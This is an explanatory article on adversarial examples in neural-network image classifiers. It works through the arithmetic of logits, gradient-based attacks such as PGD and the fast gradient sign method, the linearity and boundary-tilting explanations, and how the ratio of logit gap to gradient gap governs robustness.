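# Adversarial examples in neural networks: why small input changes flip predictions, and what bounding the logits does

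## Adversarial examples and the parts of a classifier

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a machine-learning model mislabel it. In the textbook case, an attacker takes a photograph that a neural network classifies correctly and alters the brightness of its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The network then puts the altered picture in an unrelated class. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect. Researchers first reported the weakness in deep networks in 2013, and networks trained in the ordinary way still have it. Engineers worry about it because classifiers now filter malware and read medical scans, and theorists are puzzled that the same networks are very accurate on unaltered images.

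### From pixels to a predicted class

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which programmers usually divide by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. The resulting list is the pixel vector x, a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

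The vector then passes through the network's layers. A typical layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b and replaces every negative result with zero, which gives max(0, Wx + b). The output of one layer is the input of the next. The last layer skips the replacement step and returns one raw score per class, called a logit. The usual design doesn't bound the logits, so they can be any real number.

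A function called softmax turns the logits z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives a picture of a cat the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for ship. The exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 0.37, which add up to 62.36. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, so the predicted class is cat. Adding 100 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. To change the prediction, a perturbation must therefore change the logit gap, which is the correct class's logit minus a rival's. Here the gap between cat and dog is 2, and a perturbation that pushes it below zero changes the prediction to dog.

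During training, a loss function scores each prediction. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. The cat picture has a loss of 0.133, but the loss would be 2.133 if the true label were dog. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

An attacker applies the same calculus to the image x and leaves the weights fixed. The input gradient, g, is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel value. For a small enough perturbation δ, the loss at x + δ is approximately the loss at x plus the inner product of g and δ. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation to interpret the input gradient as a map of where a model is locally sensitive. To raise the loss quickly, the attacker changes each pixel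 value in the direction given by the sign of its entry in g.

### Budgets, attackers and scores

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are two common measures of a perturbation's size. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. For the perturbation (3, −4, 0), the ℓ2 norm is 5 and the ℓ∞ norm is 4.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm an attacker's perturbation may have. On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets an attacker change all 3,072 colour values in an image at once, each by at most 8 levels, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Budgets in different norms can't be compared by number alone. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, about sixteen times 8/255, yet Bunzel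 (2026), in *VanillaBench*, a comparison of defended and ordinary classifiers, treats it as the weaker threat.

Attackers also differ in what they know. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the network's architecture, parameters, loss function and gradients, and the details of any defence. A black-box attacker knows none of this and must either work from the network's outputs or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope they also fool the target.

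The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

Here L is the loss for the true label y, and α is the step size. Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. The attacker recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats. In one of their reference tests, Wang and colleagues take 50 steps of 1/255 within a budget of 8/255. Eight steps can move a pixel to the edge of its allowed range, so most of the run corrects the direction as the gradient changes. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

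PGD climbs to a local maximum of the loss and could miss a much higher one. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. The evidence is experimental and assumes that the network's gradients are a useful guide to increasing the loss.

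Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples and measured its accuracy at 87.3% on clean images. At a budget of 8 pixel levels, it scored 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Each measured figure is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find errors that the first one missed. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists one network at 71.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. That network's score fell to 64.20% when evaluators added adversarial examples made on the network its builders had started from.

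### The discovery in deep networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They set out to test an assumption that seemed safe in computer vision: if a network classifies an image correctly, it also classifies correctly every image within some very small distance of it. For an image x and a wrong label l they looked for the smallest perturbation r that would produce that label:

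minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here f is the classifier and m is the number of pixel values. The second condition keeps the result a valid image. This problem looks for the smallest change that produces label l, whereas PGD maximises the loss within a fixed limit on the size of the change. Solving the problem exactly is hard for a deep network, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced the requirement that the classifier output the wrong label l with a penalty. They used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, to minimise c·|r| plus the loss for label l, and searched over the weight c for a small perturbation that made the classifier output l.

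"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tested a search for adversarial examples on quite different models. Six were classifiers for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels each. Another was AlexNet, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The last was a car detector built on QuocNet, a network of about a billion parameters trained on about ten million unlabelled YouTube images. The search found an adversarial example for every image tried on every network.

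Szegedy and colleagues fooled the classifiers with tiny changes. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale. For AlexNet, it averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or less than two of the 255 pixel levels. AlexNet classified every altered picture printed in the paper as "ostrich", whatever its subject. Fooling the MNIST classifiers took larger distortions, between 0.058 and 0.14. The table lists those distortions with each model's ordinary test error and its error under random Gaussian noise. The linear classifiers differ in weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

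| MNIST classifier | Test error | Average distortion that brought accuracy to 0% | Error under random noise of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 10.1% |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 18.3% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% |
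| Autoencoder features | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.8% |

The network with hidden layers of 100 units made no errors under random noise of size 0.1 and only 5% errors under noise of size 0.3. Chosen perturbations made it fail every time with an average size of 0.058, about a fifth of the larger noise. So the direction of a change matters far more than its size, and testing a network with random noise reveals almost nothing about its vulnerability to chosen perturbations.

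High test accuracy did not indicate robustness either. Fooling the model that got one digit in five wrong took the largest distortion, and fooling a model with under 2% error took the smallest. Six small classifiers do not establish a rule, and weight decay varied along with accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples hard to reconcile with good generalisation. They suggested that these examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near virtually every test image, much as rational numbers lie near every real number. They did not know how common such examples were. Some of the examples also fooled networks trained on entirely different data, so they were not specific to one set of weights.

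The same paper brought in a quantity that runs through much of the later work on defences. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. If a network φ has the constant L, then for every image x and perturbation r

‖φ(x) − φ(x + r)‖ ≤ L · ‖r‖

Multiplying the constants of each layer gives an upper bound on L for the whole network. For AlexNet's eight weighted layers, the bounds ranged from 2.75 in the first to 11 in the fifth, and their product is about 790,000, excluding the normalisation layers. A large bound proves little, because it describes a worst case that real images may never meet. But a small enough bound guarantees that no perturbation within the budget can move the logits far enough to close the gap, so no attack within that budget can succeed.

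Computer security researchers had meanwhile developed nearly the same attack. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 conference paper posted openly in 2017, describes running gradient descent on a classifier's score and projecting the result back whenever it moves more than a fixed distance from the starting point. The attack altered a handwritten "3" so that a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, labeled it a "7". The main application was evading detectors that identify malicious PDF files from keyword counts. An attacker can easily add keywords to such a file but can hardly remove any, yet adding five to ten almost always got the file past a linear detector. Attackers who did not know the detector did nearly as well by using a substitute trained on 100 files.

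The neural networks in that study at first seemed much harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues traced this to the score being almost flat far from the decision boundary, which made the gradient close to zero and stalled the descent. The networks had seemed robust because the attack was failing, and it evaded them too once the researchers added a term that drew the search towards legitimate files.

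### Whether current models are still vulnerable

Adversarial examples still flip many predictions, even in defended networks. The undefended network that RobustBench lists as a baseline for CIFAR-10 labels 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but 0.0% under attack with a budget of 8/255. The top-ranked defended network scores 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack, so the attack still overturns about a fifth of its correct answers. Average robust accuracy is 53.44% among the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks, published between 2018 and 2024, that Bunzel collected for the same budget. For 30 ImageNet networks at 4/255, it is 46.69%.

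Vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, are also vulnerable. They process images with much the same machinery as earlier classifiers, and Wang and colleagues describe visual input as an attack surface that has persisted across generations of systems. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) measures this vulnerability in CLIP, a widely used vision-language model. On Caltech101, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, undefended CLIP had less than 3% robust accuracy under every variant of a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255. With the paper's proposed defence, robust accuracy stayed above 99% against attacks that were not designed to counter it. When attackers optimised through the defence, robust accuracy fell to 50.79% in one test and 1.29% in another.

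Balli, Stendardo and colleagues attacked a network that rates how clearly an object shows up in CT scans of a plastic test body (*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, 2026). Altering the images by a single gradient step, too faint to see, made the network misclassify up to 75% of them.

Shifting pixel values by a few levels is enough to erase a logit gap that training widened, and it is not obvious why such a small change suffices. Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the correct class has a probability of exactly 1, and softmax returns 1 only for an infinite logit gap, so training keeps rewarding larger gaps even on images the network already classifies correctly. Some researchers have proposed penalising or capping the logits as a defence. This could work only if the logits' unlimited growth is part of what makes networks fragile, and a network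 can have very large logits and fail for another reason.

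## How many tiny changes add up to a large one

An attacker who can change each pixel by only a few levels can still change a logit by a large amount, because the small effects of changing every pixel add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this fact to explain adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that even a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum has this weakness if it has enough inputs. Researchers had previously tended to blame the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

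### The arithmetic of a weighted sum

Take a classifier that computes one score from an image, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and picks one of two labels depending on whether the score exceeds a threshold. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If the attacker may change each input by at most ε, each term wᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ is +ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. The best perturbation is therefore η = ε·sign(w), and it raises the score by

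ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average absolute size of a weight. With the three weights 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03, for example, the perturbation is (ε, −ε, ε) and the score rises by 0.06ε. To lower the score, the attacker reverses all the signs.

The budget ε limits the change to each input, but the shift has one term per input, so it grows with the number of inputs. If ε is 8/255 and m is 0.01, the shift is about 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs. For an ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, the shift is about 47, far larger than the gap of 2 between cat and dog in the earlier worked example.

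Now suppose the attacker picks each sign by tossing a coin. About half the changes push the score up and the rest push it down, so most of the effect cancels and the average shift is zero. If every weight has size m, each change shifts the score by εm in one direction or the other, which gives a variance of (εm)². The variances of the n independent changes add up to n(εm)², so the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the total shift, is εm√n.

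| Number of inputs | Shift with signs matched to the weights | Typical shift with random signs | Ratio (√n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.96 | 0.017 | 55 |
| 150,528 | 47 | 0.12 | 388 |

The ratio is lower if the weights differ in size, about 0.8√n for normally distributed weights. This ratio explains why small networks tested on MNIST were unaffected by random noise but failed every time on smaller, chosen perturbations.

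The factor of √n can also hold for deep networks, even though they are not weighted sums. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that if the boundaries between classes are flat enough, random noise must be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label. By the same result, an attacker restricted to a random subspace of k dimensions needs a perturbation √(n/k) times as long as the smallest one. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation needs to be only ten times as long. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that most practical networks, like linear classifiers, tolerate noise of very large variance, and takes this as a sign that their boundaries are simple near the data.

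Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that a classifier should ignore such changes, because an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range and smaller differences carry no information about the scene. A weighted sum still adds these differences up. They compared the effect to "accidental steganography", in which the model responds to a faint signal because it lines up with the weights, even though the picture contains much stronger signals.

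### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector, but a small perturbation η changes its loss by approximately g·η, where g is the input gradient. This is a weighted sum with g in place of w, so the same reasoning gives the best perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget:

η = ε·sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient computation per image, whereas the earlier L-BFGS attack ran a whole optimisation. Under the approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule for other norms. Under an ℓ2 budget, for instance, the best perturbation points along g and the predicted rise is ε‖g‖₂.

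The method finds the worst perturbation exactly for logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into the probability of one of two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% after the attack with ε = 0.25. They also attacked a shallow softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers, and maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums.

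| Model | Data | ε | Error after the attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These budgets are large. On MNIST, 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 grey levels, eight times the budget now usual for CIFAR-10, and anyone can see the change. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it was acceptable because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and people still read the altered digits easily. Their CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it does not convert directly into pixel levels. A demonstration on GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet network, used a budget of 0.007, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and still changed the label of a photograph.

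If adversarial changes do their damage by matching the signs of the gradient, adding random noise to the training images should hardly help. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on maxout networks for MNIST. A network trained without noise had an error rate of 89.4% against the fast gradient sign method. Training with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel gave 86.2%, and training with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε gave 90.4%. The average inner product of zero-mean noise with any fixed direction is zero, so the noise almost never moves a training image far in the direction an attacker would choose.

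Training on examples made by the single-step attack cut the error rate against that same attack to 17.9%. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, tested with a more precise attack and found that a few extra rounds of training on fast gradient sign examples could even reduce robustness.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether the weakness comes from quirks of individual networks, which would average out over many. They trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. The ensemble still had an error rate of 91.1% against perturbations computed for the whole group, and 87.9% against perturbations computed for a single member. Averaging removed almost none of the error, so the weakness must be largely common to all twelve.

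### Why they thought networks "too linear"

Designers make networks nearly linear on purpose, because gradients pass well through nearly linear parts, which makes training easier. The rectified linear unit, which returns max(0, z), is linear on each side of zero, and maxout units are piecewise linear. Older sigmoid units flatten out for large inputs, but engineers tune those networks to stay mostly in the steep, nearly straight middle of the curve. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that this near-linearity also lets small changes accumulate from the pixels to the logits, so making networks easier to train makes them less robust.

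They checked this by moving one MNIST image steadily along its fast gradient sign direction and plotting all ten logits. The curves were visibly made of straight segments. The wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε, which was evidence against the suggestion that adversarial examples are scattered through the input space like rational numbers among the reals. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) have since found regions of adversarial examples that are broad in many dimensions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the closest point on the decision boundary, then for the closest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distances grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between those 50.

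Goodfellow and colleagues did not think depth itself caused adversarial examples. A linear model cannot keep its scores constant around every training image and still give different classes different scores. A network with a hidden layer can represent such a function if it has enough units, but the standard training loss does not reward it for doing so.

### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the dimension argument unconvincing. The shift w·η grows in proportion to n, but so does the clean score w·x if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. Their ratio then stays constant, so more pixels give the attacker no advantage.

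One experiment tested the effect of image size with a linear support vector machine that separated 3s from 7s, first at the original 28 by 28 pixels and then at 200 by 200, which increased the number of inputs by a factor of 51. Both classifiers had a test error of 2.7%. The ℓ2 perturbation that caused 99% of the digits to be misclassified had a length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The altered digits looked equally distorted at both sizes.

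Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem without any adversarial examples. Each image had 100 by 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier gave the left half weights near 0 and the right half weights near 1, so it scores a black image about 0 and a white one about 5,000, and the boundary is near 2,500. At a budget of 8/255, the formula εmn gives a shift of 157, about a sixteenth of the distance to the boundary. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, and a person would then also be unsure of the class.

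Linearity and many inputs are not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin proposed that they appear when the boundary lies close to the data, and described how this can happen without losing accuracy. Natural images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt far along a direction in which the images barely vary and still separate them correctly.

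If a linear classifier's weight vector has length 1, the score is the signed distance to the boundary. Suppose the vector points from the average image of one class to the average image of the other. Tilting it by an angle δ towards a direction in which no image varies multiplies every score by cos δ. The signs stay the same, so every label stays the same, but every image is now closer to the boundary. A tilt of 60 degrees halves the distances, and one of 89 degrees leaves less than 2% of them.

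The effect persists even when data vary slightly in most directions, as real data do. Tanay and Griffin worked out a case with normally distributed data whose variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance across it. Increasing the boundary's tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels, but it reduces the distance from a typical image to the boundary to roughly a sixth.

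Overfitting can produce such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with noise. A classifier that could tolerate some training errors tilted by only about 3 degrees, but one forced to fit every training image tilted by about 87 degrees. Barely visible, noise-like perturbations then fooled the second classifier, and they resembled the ones that fool GoogLeNet. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation, the penalty that limits the weights, raised the tilt from about 4 to 83 degrees, and test error was lowest at a tilt between these two. Tanay and Griffin suspected that a nonlinear version of this process explains adversarial examples in deep networks, but they tested only linear classifiers.

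### What survives of the dimension argument

The comparison between chosen and random perturbations still holds, because both act on the same image and the same weights, so the clean score cancels out. The formula εmn also still gives the correct size of the shift, but it leaves out the size of the score that the shift has to overcome.

Weights usually start out smaller when there are more inputs. Engineers normally begin training with random weights whose variance is 1/n, so that signals neither grow nor shrink too much from layer to layer. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that a typical weight then has a size proportional to 1/√n, which makes εmn grow like √n instead of n. With normally distributed weights and a budget of 8/255, the shift is about 1.4 for 3,072 inputs and 9.7 for 150,528. This is a sevenfold increase, compared with 49-fold in the calculation with fixed weights.

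The clean score of such a random unit has a typical size of at most 1 regardless of the number of pixels, so the attacker gains from higher dimension here. In Tanay and Griffin's digit classifier, by contrast, the weights resembled the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, so each additional pixel helped the correct class as much as it helped the attacker. Whether higher dimension favors the attacker therefore depends on how closely a classifier's weights match real differences between the classes. Boundary tilting is consistent with this, since it puts weight on directions that contribute little to the clean score but that an attacker can use in full.

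Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that most common architectures show the √n growth before training. In their experiments, the growth persisted after both ordinary training and training on PGD examples, and faded only when they strongly penalised large gradients. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found supporting evidence by shrinking high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes and attacking a range of architectures at each size. As resolution rose, attacks needed steadily less distortion to reach a given success rate.

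This does not contradict the enlarged-digit experiment, which used a linear classifier and enlarged the images by interpolation, adding pixels but no new detail. It is still unclear whether the trend comes mainly from geometry and data or from the design of the networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that each class fills an exponentially shrinking part of the input space as resolution rises. This finding undercuts several theorems that derive adversarial examples from high-dimensional geometry alone, because they assume that the images of a class are spread out.

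### How linear deep networks are near an image

The fast gradient sign method treats a network as linear over the whole perturbation. DeepFool, an attack developed by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, provides a test of that assumption. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. One step would be enough on a linear classifier, and on real networks the attack usually needed fewer than three. On average, the perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet had 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 length.

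The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single sign step, needed perturbations about two to three times as large as DeepFool's on four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, even in the ℓ∞ norm it is designed for. Part of the difference comes from how Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured it. DeepFool fitted each perturbation to its image, while the fast gradient sign method used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

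A network of rectified linear units is exactly linear within small regions of the input space, and its gradient changes abruptly at the borders between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a method that finds every such border along a line and applied it to the line between an image and its adversarial example. They found that the line from an image to its fast gradient sign example crossed many regions, although both would lie in the same region if the linear explanation held strictly. In one set of tests on ordinarily trained networks, this line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a line in a random direction. The gradient along the line also differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

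Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the core assumption of the linear explanation. They did refute its strict form, but an attack can succeed without an accurate gradient. The gradient has thousands of entries, and it can change greatly between regions while its inner product with the perturbation keeps the same sign. The loss then continues to rise, though not by the predicted amount.

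In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far linear predictions can be trusted in seven modern image encoders, the parts of a network that turn a picture into a list of features. For each image, they recorded the smallest perturbation, measured as a root-mean-square change in grey levels, at which the features departed from the linear prediction by more than 10% in size or direction. In random directions, the median was between 0.05 and 0.31 levels, depending on the encoder. For comparison, rounding a picture to whole levels introduces an error of about 0.29 levels. The usual ImageNet perturbation limit of 4 levels is between 13 and 80 times as large as these medians.

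The linear prediction failed sooner in the directions to which the encoders were most sensitive. At a change of just over one grey level, the features had moved at most 18% of the predicted distance. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports the same ordering in small networks trained on MNIST, where the approximation held about three times as far in insensitive directions as in the most sensitive ones. The gradient therefore overestimates an attack's effect most in the directions where the predicted effect is largest.

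Szymkowiak and colleagues then followed DeepFool's own steps on four ImageNet classifiers. The first step had a median size of only 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels. It would have changed a linear network's label every time, but it changed these classifiers' labels for 8.5% to 39.4% of the images. Most of the failures were near misses. In the median case, the difference between the two scores changed by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount, depending on the classifier.

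A similar pattern held for ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images that shifts every pixel according to the sign of a gradient. A shift of 0.357 grey levels changed the logarithm of the top class's probability by 31% to 64% of the amount predicted from the gradient, and the change had the predicted sign in at least 97.8% of the images. The gradient is therefore a reliable guide to the direction of the change but a poor one to its size, and multiplying it by a pixel change of several grey levels can greatly overstate the effect.

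Several studies found that robust networks are more linear than ordinary ones, which is evidence against excessive linearity as the underlying fault. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training sharply reduces the curvature of the loss around an image. They then penalised curvature directly, and the resulting networks were about as robust as adversarially trained ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted up to five times fewer linear regions along the same distance in robustly trained networks, and Paiton and colleagues measured flatter decision boundaries after adversarial training.

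Adversarial training can make a network flatter without changing how far an image can move before the network departs from its linear prediction. That distance depends on curvature relative to slope, so it stays the same if training reduces both by the same factor. This could explain why the encoder measurements seem at first to disagree. Szymkowiak and colleagues examined ResNet-50 networks, a standard image architecture, after adversarial training with budgets of different sizes. The median distance stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels, but the slope fell steeply. Between the smallest and largest training budgets, the average squared response that the gradient predicts for a random perturbation dropped by a factor of about 1,700, so the features moved about 40 times less for the same tiny change in the image.

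## The ratio that decides whether a prediction flips

The size of the perturbation needed to flip a prediction depends on how far the correct class's logit is ahead of the others and on how fast a perturbation can shrink that lead. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) estimates the smallest such perturbation by dividing the lead by the rate at which it can shrink. The estimate can be wrong about the size because it treats the network as linear around the image, but it shows how the lead and the rate affect robustness.

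### Deriving the estimate

Let z_y be the logit of the correct class and z_r the logit of a rival, so that the logit gap is G = z_y − z_r. A small perturbation δ changes each logit by approximately the inner product of δ with that logit's own input gradient. The gap at x + δ is therefore approximately

G + d·δ, where d = ∇z_y − ∇z_r

The rival overtakes the correct class when d·δ falls below −G. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best perturbation follows the signs of the gradient, as in the fast gradient sign method. Here it is δ = −ε·sign(d), which lowers the gap by ε‖d‖₁. The ℓ1 norm ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of d, and it is the gradient gap for an ℓ∞ attacker. The label flips once ε‖d‖₁ exceeds G, so the smallest sufficient change is

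ε_L = (z_y − z_r) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_r‖₁

For example, a logit gap of 4 and a gradient gap of 500 give a ratio of 4/500 = 0.008, or about two pixel levels (2/255). With the same gradient gap, the logit gap would have to be about 15.7 for the prediction to withstand the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

When there are several other classes, the one with the smallest ratio of logit gap to gradient gap is the easiest to reach, and it may not be the runner-up. A class that trails by 6 with a gradient gap of 1,000 needs a change of only 0.006, which is less than the class that trails by 4 needs.

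The ratio appears in earlier work. DeepFool uses an equivalent calculation at each step. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave the ratio for general norms and noted that it is exact for linear classifiers. Under an ℓ2 budget, the denominator is the Euclidean length of d. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) derived that version by replacing the curved boundary between two classes with a plane tangent to it.

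### Why the scale of the logits cancels out

Multiplying every logit in the example by 10 raises the logit gap to 40. It also makes every gradient ten times larger, so the gradient gap rises to 5,000 and the ratio stays at 0.008.

This result does not depend on the linear approximation. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one the largest at every input, so the network assigns the same labels and has the same adversarial examples. Only the softmax probabilities change. With two classes, a logit gap of 4 gives the correct class a probability of 0.982. Multiplying the logits by 10 brings that probability within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1, and dividing them by 10 lowers it to 0.599. Neither change affects the size of the perturbation needed to flip the prediction.

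A uniform change in logit scale therefore cannot by itself make a network more or less vulnerable. Dividing a trained network's logits by 10 leaves every prediction as easy to flip as before, though it may affect how well a particular attack finds adversarial examples. If limiting the logits makes a network more robust, it must widen the gap relative to the slope, whether by changing what the network learns in training or in some other way.

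Hein and Andriushchenko pointed out that adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the cross-entropy loss and all the differences between logits unchanged. If that function is very steep, every logit becomes very steep too, but the gradient gap stays the same. The steepness of a single logit is therefore no better a measure of vulnerability than its size.

For the same reason, logit gaps are a poor basis for comparing networks. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained the same small architecture on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The SVHN network had a larger average logit gap on attacked training images (7.55 versus 3.66) but lower accuracy on test images attacked with AutoAttack (45.6% versus 48.0%).

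Within a single network, the scale is the same for every image, so the logit gap can be informative. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) used an attack to estimate each test image's distance from the decision boundary in robustly trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. In most networks, ranking the images by logit gap gave much the same order as ranking them by estimated distance, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This may be because the gradient gap varies little from one image to the next in those networks, which would make the two rankings agree. The correlation was much weaker in two networks, both trained with methods designed to increase the distance to the boundary directly.

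### Three ways to raise the ratio

Shafahi and colleagues listed three ways to make a classifier more robust under this formula: widen the logit gap, shrink the gradients of the logits, or align those gradients with one another.

Aligning the gradients of two classes makes a prediction harder to flip because the ratio's denominator depends on the difference between them. For example, if an image has two pixels and the correct class has the gradient (3, −2), a rival with the gradient (−2, 2) gives a difference of (5, −4) and a gradient gap of 9. A rival with the gradient (2, −2) is just as steep, but the difference is (1, 0) and the gap is only 1. Here, almost any perturbation that lowers the correct logit also lowers the rival's, so the attacker needs a much larger change to flip the prediction.

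Kanai and colleagues showed that widening the gap can improve robustness if the gradients do not grow with it. During adversarial training, they replaced cross-entropy for the 40% of images in each batch with the smallest gaps. The new loss, called one-vs-the-rest, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision. In a simplified model of training, they proved that this loss eventually makes the gap twice as large as cross-entropy does. On CIFAR-10, the average gap rose from 3.66 to 4.34 while the gradient norms stayed about the same, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.0% to 49.4%. Using the new loss on more images widened the gaps further, but the network overfitted and robust accuracy fell.

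Shrinking the gradients helps only if they are the gradients of the logits, because the gradient of the loss can be small for other reasons. Kanai and colleagues found this when they tested GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to images near the boundary. GAIRAT had the smallest loss gradients of the methods they compared and kept 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD, against 52.5% for standard adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 37.7%, about ten points below that of standard adversarial training. GAIRAT's average logit gap was only 0.26, and its logits had larger gradients than its loss.

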